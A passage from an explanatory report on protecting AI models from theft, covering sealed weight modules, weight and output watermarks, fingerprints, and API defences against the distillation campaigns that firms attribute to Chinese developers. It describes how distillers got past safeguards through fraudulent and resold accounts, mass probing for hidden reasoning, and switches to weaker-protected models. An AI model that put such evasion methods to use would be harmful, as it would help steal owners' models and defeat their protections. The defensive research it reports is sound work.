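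These certificates mean that the owner must again partly trust the cloud company. The owner now depends on the company's guards, technicians and suppliers to keep interposers out of the servers, and Sakurai's scheme excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The owner still gains some protection against administrators who work only remotely and criminals who break in over the internet, because they cannot plant a device. It gains less against a state, which could reach the hardware in ways that De Meulemeester and colleagues list, including bribed or rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion. Running a closed model on a customer's premises is also much riskier than it first appears, because the customer has the machine and unlimited time to tamper with it.

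### A sealed module for the weights

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas of work in AI security, and ranked a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device built only to hold and run a model, eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that weighs importance against difficulty and marks down areas where others are already working. Microsoft and OpenAI are already working on confidential computing for AI, as are Amazon and Anthropic. The ranking reflects the judgement of a small group, since 14 people took part in the workshop that scored importance and seven others assessed difficulty.

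A trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A secure weight module would instead store the weights and do all the calculations inside one sealed enclosure, with no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions. It would accept an input, run the model and return an output, with no command for reading out a weight. The owner would write the weights once into a separate store, connected to the rest of the chip only by fixed pathways. A second, independent circuit would watch for invalid operations. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would detect it and erase its secrets.

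Companies already protect cryptographic keys with sealed devices of this kind, called hardware security modules, but those contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need something close to a full GPU inside the enclosure. Its designers would aim for a slowdown of less than 10%, but nobody has yet tested that target on a working device. Leading firms estimate that developing enclosures that can resist the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years, and *AI Security Priorities* estimates that the complete module is several years from production.

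The module is meant for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. If it worked, it would remove much of the software that attacks such as Fabricked depend on, and make physical attacks far harder than inserting a $159 board under a memory module. It would still have to return answers, and a customer could use those answers to extract the model. *AI Security Priorities* calls this an open problem and treats solving it as a precondition for the module's full benefit.

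## The case for proving ownership afterwards: watermarks and fingerprints

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face under the name miqu. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, later confirmed that it was one of the company's internal models and that an employee of a business partner with early access had made it public. Mistral's own access controls could not stop such a leak. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to show why owners need a way to identify their models after a leak.

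Mensch's word was enough because nobody else claimed the model, but owners cannot count on that. In another case from 2024, the team behind Llama3-V admitted only after public scrutiny that it had derived its model from someone else's, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

If a thief publishes an exact copy of a model, the owner can compare the two files. This comparison fails if the thief fine-tunes or compresses the model, which changes the weights, or hides it behind an API. It also fails for a student model made by extraction, which never contained the owner's weights. In these cases the evidence has to come from the suspect model's behaviour or from patterns in its weights.

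This kind of evidence works only if the owner can find and examine the thief's model. The owner may be able to do that when a competitor sells access to a copy, but not when a foreign intelligence service uses one on a closed network.

Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Xu and colleagues call anything that identifies a model a fingerprint, while others use the word only for traits that the owner did not add. The table sorts the methods by what the owner does.

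| Evidence | When the owner prepares it | What the check requires | Does a student trained on the answers inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in the weights | During training | The suspect's weights | No |
| Secret queries and answers (planted fingerprint) | During training or fine-tuning | Queries only | Only if the owner designs it for that |
| Natural fingerprint | At any time, even after the theft | The weights, for the most accurate methods | Mostly not |
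| Output watermark | While the model answers customers | Queries, though weights help greatly | Often |

### Marks in the weights

Uchida and colleagues published an early scheme of this kind in 2017. The owner chooses a secret string of, say, 64 bits and a secret table of random numbers. Besides training the model for accuracy, the owner trains the weights of one layer so that multiplying them by the secret table gives a positive number for every 1 in the string and a negative number for every 0. A large network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, so this extra goal reduces accuracy only slightly.

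To check a suspect model, the owner multiplies its weights by the same table and reads the signs of the results. An unrelated model matches each bit about half the time. Its chance of matching all 64 is 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion, so the evidence is still strong even if quite a few bits are damaged.

This check requires the suspect model's weights, which can be difficult to get. An owner could have run it on miqu, which anyone could download, but a company that sells access to a stolen model has no reason to hand over the file. The check also does not work against extraction, because the student's weights come from separate training that never included the second goal.

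### Secret queries and answers

In 2018 Adi and colleagues proposed a watermark that an owner can check through an API. They added some abstract paintings, each with a label chosen in advance, to the training data of an image classifier. The trained model might label one painting "truck", which another model would do only by chance. The owner keeps the paintings secret, sends them to a suspect model, and counts how many of the chosen labels it returns.

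Suppose the owner has 20 secret images, each with a chosen label, and the classifier has 10 possible labels. An innocent model that guesses would match each chosen label one time in ten, so its chance of matching at least 10 of the 20 is about 7 in a million. Ten matches are therefore strong evidence of copying. The owner can usually detect even a damaged copy, since one that still gives each chosen label 70% of the time would reach 10 matches in 98% of tests.

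The calculation depends on the one-in-ten figure. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how often unmarked models gave the secret answers of nine other schemes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The rates ranged from 0.9% to 18.6%. At 18.6%, an innocent model would reach 10 matches about once in 700 tests, 200 times as often as the calculation suggests.

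The calculation also treats the 20 answers as independent. If the secret images look alike and share one label, a model that happens to give that label to one of them will probably give it to most of the others. An owner should therefore try the secret images on many unmarked models before relying on them.

Early schemes of this type usually failed against extraction because the thief queries the teacher with ordinary photographs, so the student is never trained on the teacher's labels for abstract paintings. Yang and colleagues found that the marked network used largely separate groups of neurons for the secret images and the ordinary ones, which helps explain why a student could learn the main task without the mark. EWE, a scheme from 2021, was designed to make these groups overlap. When Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and even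 the marked model gave the secret answer only 19% of the time.

DeepTracer builds its secret images from ordinary ones. The owner picks four very different categories, shrinks a photograph from each to a quarter of its size, and joins them into a collage. The label is the category that an unmarked model rates least likely for such collages. Because the collages are made of familiar material, a student model that learns the main task well tends to learn the secret labels too. The owner then simulates a theft and keeps only the collages that get the secret label from both the marked model and the simulated copy, but not from an unmarked model.

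On three image collections, the marked models gave the secret answer every time and the unmarked models never did, while accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. The result for unmarked models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the owner discards any collage for which an unmarked model gives the secret answer. A different model that was not copied from the owner's could still give the secret answer for some of the remaining collages.

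Language models need a different version of this idea because they write text instead of choosing a label. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes the usual form. The owner fine-tunes the model to respond to a secret prompt with a set phrase, then checks whether a suspect model's answer to that prompt begins with the phrase. An unrelated model is very unlikely to produce a rare phrase by accident. But a strange prompt stands out, so a thief can filter it out before it reaches the model.

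Recent designs hide the fingerprint in ordinary conversation. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's signature over many natural-looking queries, so it is visible only when the owner combines the answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its conclusions according to certain templates when it writes about a chosen subject. The owner asks ordinary questions about that subject and counts how often the templates appear. Because the pattern appears in normal answers, a student model can pick it up through distillation. One student crossed the threshold for ownership when only 5% of its distillation data came from the chosen subject.

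### Traits that nobody planted

Natural fingerprints are the only option for an owner who did not mark a model before losing it. They also don't affect the model's quality. Training starts from random weights and involves many choices of data and settings, so two separately trained models differ in ways that persist through moderate changes.

Some methods read the fingerprint directly from the model's file. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the singular values of certain tables of weights. These numbers describe how strongly a table stretches its input in different directions, and an auditor can calculate them without running the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead records how the model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer.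 This fingerprint takes up about 0.3 megabytes, so an owner can easily keep one for every version of a model.

In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) tested this approach on models that handle images and text. Many such models contain the same language model, which can make unrelated products look like copies. Their method, AttnPrint, therefore measures the model's attention to different parts of an image as it processes each word of a question. It filters out the fine detail, which fine-tuning tends to disturb, and compares the rest layer by layer.

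The evaluation of AttnPrint relied partly on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. AttnPrint reached 0.99. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated models, it caught 96% of the models made by fine-tuning, compressing, pruning or merging an original. The best method that could only query the model reached an AUC of 0.77 and caught at most 34%.

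Distillation defeated all seven earlier fingerprinting methods that Huang and colleagues tested. They trained 64 student models on the answers of four teachers, and the methods' AUCs all fell between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance. A student starts from its own weights and keeps most of its traits, so it still resembles the model it was before distillation more than it resembles its teacher.

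Their second method, DistillTrace, uses the teacher model's probabilities to test whether a suspect model learned from it. The owner puts the same questions to the suspect and to several reference models unconnected with the teacher, then calculates the probability the teacher assigns to each answer. If the teacher consistently assigns higher probabilities to the suspect's answers than to the others, the suspect has probably learned from it. The reference models are needed because the teacher will assign a high probability to any competent model's answer to an easy question.

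With 200 questions and four reference models, DistillTrace reached an AUC of 0.85 and caught 33% of student models while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent ones. Querying the suspect model would cost about $0.57. When the suspect's operator used different settings for picking words, the share caught fell to 10%. An owner could use this cheap test to decide which models to investigate further, but its false positive rate makes it weak proof by itself.

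### A certificate for classifiers

Most of these methods rely on a threshold that researchers chose by experiment. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) derives one with mathematical limits on both false accusations and missed copies.

The method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes while producing its answer. The owner adds random noise to its own model's embeddings before offering the model to customers. To check a suspect model, the owner runs both models on a set of test inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings, which measures how much one model's embeddings reveal about the other's. The score is zero if the embeddings are unrelated. A student imitates its teacher closely, so its score should be higher than an independent model's.

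The noise puts an upper limit on the score. The limit is β = nΔ²/(2σ²), where n is the number of inputs, Δ is the largest difference between the embeddings of two neighbouring inputs, and σ is the strength of the noise. The threshold lies somewhat below this limit:

τ = β[1 − ρ exp(−Qβ/(ηd|V|))]

Here Q is the number of queries the thief could make, d is the length of the embedding, |V| is the number of test inputs, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. More queries allow a closer copy, so the threshold rises with Q. The owner judges any suspect that scores above τ to be a copy.

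If a copy's true score is I, the probability of missing it is at most exp(−2|V|(I − τ)²/C²), where C is the most a single test input can change the estimate. A similar limit applies to false accusations, and both limits shrink exponentially as the owner adds test inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced one network's accuracy from 95.7% to 94.7%, and three other networks lost less. CREDIT separated copies from innocent models perfectly on all four networks, with an AUC of 100 out of 100, while four older watermarks and fingerprints scored between 41 and 80. The older methods' scores are all consistent with a test on 81 pairs of models, for example nine copies each paired with nine innocent models, so the perfect result probably rests on a small sample. CREDIT took about 22 seconds per check, compared with 73 to 189 seconds for the older methods.

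The certificate protects innocent models only if their true scores are below the threshold. Two companies that separately train models to recognise cats will produce embeddings that share some information, and no theorem establishes how much. The check also requires the suspect model's embeddings, which are unavailable through an API that returns only labels. Shen and colleagues tested classifiers of images and molecules, which are far smaller and simpler than a leading language model.

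### Watermarks that a student inherits

An output watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists change at every step, so a reader without the key sees no pattern, while the owner can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

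In 2024 Tom Sander and four colleagues showed that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weaker form of the watermark. They called this effect radioactivity, and the owner can use it to detect extraction.

To look for it, the owner feeds the suspect many pieces of text, each ending in a different combination of tokens, and checks whether the next token the suspect produces is green. An innocent model was trained without the owner's key, so it should choose green tokens no more often than chance. If g is the share of green tokens observed, γ is the share expected by chance and n is the number of tests, the probability that an innocent model reaches g is at most

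p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so γ = 0.5, and the suspect picks green 5,200 times out of 10,000. Then g = 0.52, and p = exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = exp(−8), or about 0.0003. This formula is conservative, and when each test is a simple green-or-red count, the exact probability is about ten times smaller.

An excess of two percentage points is therefore convincing over 10,000 tests, but over 1,000 tests it gives p = 0.45, which is no evidence. If a student model shows half the excess, the owner needs four times as many tests to reach the same p. The owner also has to count how many suspects it has tested, because 3,000 innocent models would produce about one p-value as low as 0.0003 if the formula were exact.

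### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The green-list method raises every green token's score by the same amount, whether or not the token suits the sentence. This makes the text worse, often with little effect on a student model trained on it. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) tried to concentrate the loss of quality where it would mark the student most strongly.

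The owner doesn't know which student the thief will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. For each candidate token, the method estimates how much the proxy's preference for green tokens would increase if it were trained on that token. Calculating this exactly would take a separate backward pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, so the researchers assumed that training can shift every token's score about equally easily. They proved this assumption only for a proxy in which training changes nothing but the last layer.

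The resulting adjustment to a token's score is q × (1 − L) if the token is green and −q × L if it is red, where q is the probability the proxy gives that token and L is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. The owner multiplies the adjustment by a strength setting, λ, and adds it to the teacher's own score. The table shows a made-up example with four possible next words, where L = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

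| Candidate | List | Proxy's probability | Older method adds | New method adds, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | Green | 0.5 | A fixed amount | 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.20 |
| overcast | Red | 0.3 | Nothing | −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18 |
| damp | Green | 0.1 | The same fixed amount | 0.1 × 0.4 = +0.04 |
| windy | Red | 0.1 | Nothing | −0.1 × 0.6 = −0.06 |

The older method favours "damp" and "grey" equally. The new one mostly favours "grey", which fits the sentence better and which a student model is more likely to learn to repeat.

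Xu and colleagues tested the method on 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 8,192 conversation prompts from OASST1, and 674 programming tasks from MBPP. The teachers had 7 billion weights, and the proxies and students had about 3 billion. The student was the same model as the proxy in half of the set-ups and came from a different family in the other half. In the main tests, the owner did not have the exact answers the student had trained on and used fresh ones instead.

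The new method gave a better trade-off between text quality and strength of evidence on all three collections. On GSM8K, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the p-value was 0.01 for the new method and 0.09 for the old. That is a large relative improvement, but an innocent model could still produce a p-value that low up to one time in a hundred.

In the most realistic test, the student models came from a different family and the owner could only query them. The researchers trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. With the threshold set strictly enough to flag none of the students trained on unmarked answers, the new method detected 55% of those trained on marked answers, and the old method detected 24%. Even with no false positives among 100 students, the true false-positive rate could be up to about 3%, so this test alone does not establish that accusations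 would be safe.

The mark also made the teacher less accurate. In that comparison the teacher solved 67% of the GSM8K problems, against about 80% with a weaker setting of the same method. Because no company would accept such a loss for its paying customers, Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the answers to requests that already look like extraction. But a thief may also collect unmarked answers, for instance through accounts that nobody suspects, and train on the mixture. In the researchers' tests, the evidence from both methods weakened as the share of marked answers fell. The new method stayed ahead except at very low shares, where neither worked well.

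Both methods gave much stronger evidence when the owner had the student's exact training data, which it might have if it can identify the suspect's account in its own records. The new method still gave the better trade-off in most set-ups, but the two were about level on the programming tasks, and on the mathematics problems when the student came from a different family.

### TextSeal, with and without the student's weights

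Some watermarks avoid the loss of quality by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged and replacing only the source of randomness. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Meta. The software uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

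Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.8 and "overcast" 0.2, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. The values are 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 for "grey" and 0.9^5 = 0.59 for "overcast", so the software writes "overcast". Across many contexts, the software still chooses "grey" exactly 80% of the time. The owner can later recalculate the key's numbers and see that the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers.

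With one key, the model would give the same answer every time a customer repeated a question, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys to add some variety. Over 12 tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and common sense, the marked and unmarked models both averaged 70.6% at the usual setting, although the marked one did about 2 points worse on programming. Human judges compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. They preferred the marked answer 643 times, the unmarked one 620 times, and neither in the rest.

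To test radioactivity, Sander and colleagues had a teacher with 14 billion weights solve 5,000 mathematics problems, then used 2,352 of its solutions to train a student with 3 billion weights. The student's GSM8K score rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, so the watermark did not stop it from benefiting. The test for the watermark gave p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, which for practical purposes rules out coincidence.

However, that test used the student's weights and the exact solutions on which it had trained. An outsider investigating a commercial rival would normally have neither. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, examined what an owner can find through queries alone. The researchers distilled 1,200 students from a teacher that used TextSeal, and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. The existing query-only test caught 1.3% of the students when the watermark chose its numbers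 based on the three preceding tokens, as in the TextSeal experiment, and 29% when it used only one preceding token. That test can use only token combinations that recur in the suspect's text, and longer combinations recur less often.

Their own method raised these figures to 45% and 79%. The owner collects answers from the suspect model and generates a set of answers from the teacher under the true key and under each of 999 decoy keys. For each set, the owner calculates how training on it would shift the weights of a small, unmarked model. The owner then removes the shifts that text from ordinary models also causes, and checks which key's remaining shift is closest in direction to the suspect's. An innocent model has no connection with any of the keys, so the true key would rank first only by luck, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. That is the p-value when the true key ranks first. Stronger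 proof would require more decoys, each with its own set of answers from the teacher.

How the thief releases the stolen model matters more than which watermark the owner chooses. If the thief publishes the weights of the student, the model trained on the owner's model's answers, an output watermark can give overwhelming evidence of theft (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹⁰), provided the owner can also find the answers it sold. If the thief offers only an API, the best current method has about a 45% chance of detecting the theft, and further training the student on other data can lower that chance.

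Text watermarks also fail if the teacher only grades the student's attempts, because the student then never sees the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark the grades so that the form of the student's answers and its problem-solving strategies gradually take on a secret pattern. The mark remained detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than that training did.

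### Marks already in use

Leading companies are adopting output watermarks for a different reason, which is to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that new Claude models would mark their text with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which also changes only the source of randomness. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the same code of practice, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?*. In the TextSeal experiment, a student also inherited a SynthID watermark, so these companies may be able to use the marks they add for regulators to detect students of their own models.

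The watermark will be weakest in some of the material that distillers want most. Anthropic says code generally carries less of it, because a program often breaks if the model picks a different word. Short texts and factual statements also carry less of it.

The watermark also doesn't identify the customer who received the text. Customers publish Claude's answers on websites, and a developer that collects web pages for training will pick up some of the marked text without opening an account. A positive test can therefore show that a model learned from Claude's text, but not how its developer got that text. To prove that the developer extracted it by querying Claude, the owner also needs records of who sent the queries.

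## The case for guarding the outputs: monitoring, limits and altered answers

A commercial model has to answer its customers, and a thief can train another model on those answers without access to the weights. No owner appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but Anthropic alone has reported over 200 million request-and-answer exchanges with Claude that it attributes to companies training rival models. Encryption, two-party approval and egress limits could not have stopped these exchanges, because the requests came through an interface that Anthropic built to provide answers.

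The defences therefore have to work at the API. An owner can check who its customers are, limit how much each can ask, look for suspicious patterns, withhold the parts of an answer most useful for training a copy, or change the answers so that a model trained on them learns less.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through services that resell it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described newer campaigns, most of them larger.

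| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
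| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

At its July pace, DeepSeek would have matched its entire earlier campaign in about four hours. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can count only the activity it recognises.

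The developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Grades of this kind provide the feedback for the more elaborate form of distillation.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same customers. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly to a new model, so the links to particular staff are better evidence.

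Other American companies have made similar complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee in February 2026 about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that targeted its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

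These are accusations by competitors. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Its reports give enough detail about dates, volumes and accounts to be credible, but outsiders lack the records needed to check the attributions.

### Verified accounts and rate limits

An owner can ask customers to prove who they are. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. It can now also require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Identity checks are weaker against resellers who sign up with false identities and stolen payment cards, and they inconvenience other customers.

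A rate limit caps how many requests an account may make in an hour or a day. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, one every 100 seconds. With a cap of 200 a day, Alibaba would have needed nearly 15,000 accounts to keep that pace. The campaign could still have gone ahead, but each extra account costs money and gives the model's owner another chance to notice it.

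Smaller campaigns can stay under any cap that honest customers would accept. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests came from more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 per account per day. An ordinary programmer could easily make more requests than that. Rate limits also do little against a distiller who wants one narrow skill. In Meta's TextSeal experiment, 2,352 solutions from the teacher model were enough to make a small student model much better at school mathematics. One account limited to 200 requests a day could collect that many in 12 days.

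### Finding accounts that act together

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that US agencies have published for identifying suspicious accounts. These include nonstop use, a new subscription that reaches its maximum almost at once, and an individual's subscription that handles as much traffic as a whole company.

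Other signs appear only when the owner compares accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send it, but when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, someone is probably collecting training data. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing can show which accounts belong together.

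Grouping accounts matters because banning them one at a time is slow, and attackers can easily replace the ones they lose. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts and act against all of them. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic sometimes bans accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign.

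Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise requests that try to extract a model's capabilities. It blocks a request when it is confident that the request is part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on distilling hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then distilled the skill from an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose protections they judged to be weaker.

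Model owners could respond by sharing what they know. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and a reseller may spread its traffic over several model providers, so each sees only part of it. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Routine sharing between competitors would need an organiser and some legal protection for participants. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies called for such sharing but did not settle how to provide either.

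### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

An owner can also make each answer less informative by hiding the probabilities that some APIs show for the possible next tokens. A student trained only on the word "grey" learns that "grey" was a suitable choice. If it is also trained on the teacher's probabilities, such as 50% for "grey", 30% for "overcast" and 10% for "damp", it learns how the teacher ranked the alternatives, so it gets more out of each question. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the threat of distillation gives owners a reason to hide the probabilities. It also cites research that recovered part of a commercial model's weights through queries. However, some honest developers use the probabilities to judge how sure a model is of its answer, and hiding them takes that away.

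The model's reasoning is even more valuable. Leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this reasoning can contain information the final answer leaves out. A student model trained on it can learn how to approach a problem as well as the solution. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide the full reasoning, and Claude's customers see a summary. Anthropic encrypts the original and has restricted which accounts and models can use it later in a conversation.

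Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the number of hidden reasoning tokens harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic measured this on its own platform, and KultureGeek points out that the figure does not show whether distillers have moved to other providers. The figure also cannot include extraction that Anthropic failed to notice.

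Even a large percentage cut can leave a lot of data. If the reduction applied equally to every exchange, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would shrink from 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 and 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total for the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February.

OpenAI tested its protections with automated attacks that adapted to the defence. On average, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards it launched with, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. However, a distiller who can keep trying needs only a few successes to learn what works. Anthropic describes one developer that sent over 12,000 test requests, nearly all of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. At a success rate of 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would produce about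 24 successes. Owners therefore also need to spot repeated failures and ban the accounts responsible. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint announced in October 2026 that it had found a flaw in OpenAI's protection of hidden reasoning.

None of this hides the final answers. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can significantly improve a student model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

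### Answers that teach a student less

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the words of the teacher's reasoning so that training on them makes a student worse. Some of the same researchers later developed antidistillation fingerprinting, a similar method meant to mark the student instead of damaging it.

As in the fingerprinting method, a small proxy model stands in for the thief's unknown student. The owner measures the proxy's error on a set of problems, such as a mathematics benchmark, and calculates the gradient g, the direction of change in the proxy's weights that would increase this error fastest. The owner then copies the proxy and moves the copy's weights a tiny step, ε, in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at these problems than the original.

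At every step of an answer, the owner compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token x:

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for the proxy's original weights. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, Δ is positive, and training on that token would tend to push a student towards the same damage. For very small steps, the increase in a token's probability from damaging the proxy is proportional to the increase in the proxy's error from training on that token. The owner therefore only needs to run two small models, which saves a lot of computation.

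The software then picks the next token with a probability proportional to

exp[log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x)]

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature (a setting for how random the choice is) and λ sets the strength of the alteration. Suppose τ is 1, and the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the second word's chance rises from 40% to 64%. A word that the teacher considers absurd starts from such a low probability that a small alteration barely helps it.

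Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a proxy and a student with about 3 billion each, from different model families. Their main comparison was between antidistillation sampling and raising the temperature, which also makes the teacher's text less useful for training. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, while a student trained on its reasoning did worse than if it had never trained on it. With temperature alone, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did that badly.

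A score of 70% is still a real loss. The same teacher solved 80.5% of school mathematics problems even at a fairly high temperature, so the protection lowered its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. The text also got worse. In a sample answer at the 70.8% setting, the teacher outputs "fiber" several times, then an apology that it can only help with an unrelated kind of computer request, and then a correct solution. At a weaker setting, with 82.0% accuracy, the reasoning reads almost normally, apart from a few stray words near the end.

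*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable, as well as whether the answer is correct. An accuracy score counts a correct answer even when the reasoning before it is nonsense, which doesn't help a customer who wants to check the working. Another approach rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has finished it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to around 10%, about what it would get by guessing.

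A student model's score immediately after distillation may also overstate the protection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that further training can undo such defences. Leading owners now hide their models' full reasoning, which leaves less for these methods to protect. They could alter the final answers instead, but customers would then receive any mistakes this introduced.

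### The joint advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies published an official warning to AI companies. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They recommended three actions:

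- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, and act on them;
- subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the campaigns pay off less;
- share intelligence between model developers, cloud companies and services that resell access.

For the second action, Help Net Security reports that owners could shorten the reasoning, reach the same correct answer by different routes, vary the style, or move a suspect to a weaker model without saying so. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs so that each one reveals less. More noise gives more protection but makes the model less accurate.

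The case against DeepSeek contains an error in its dates. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have helped to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the alleged distillation period.

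The mistake does not clear DeepSeek, because the list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time. But it weakens the agencies' argument about cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the V3 technical report, so only distillation before V3's release is relevant, and the agencies do not estimate how much of it took place.

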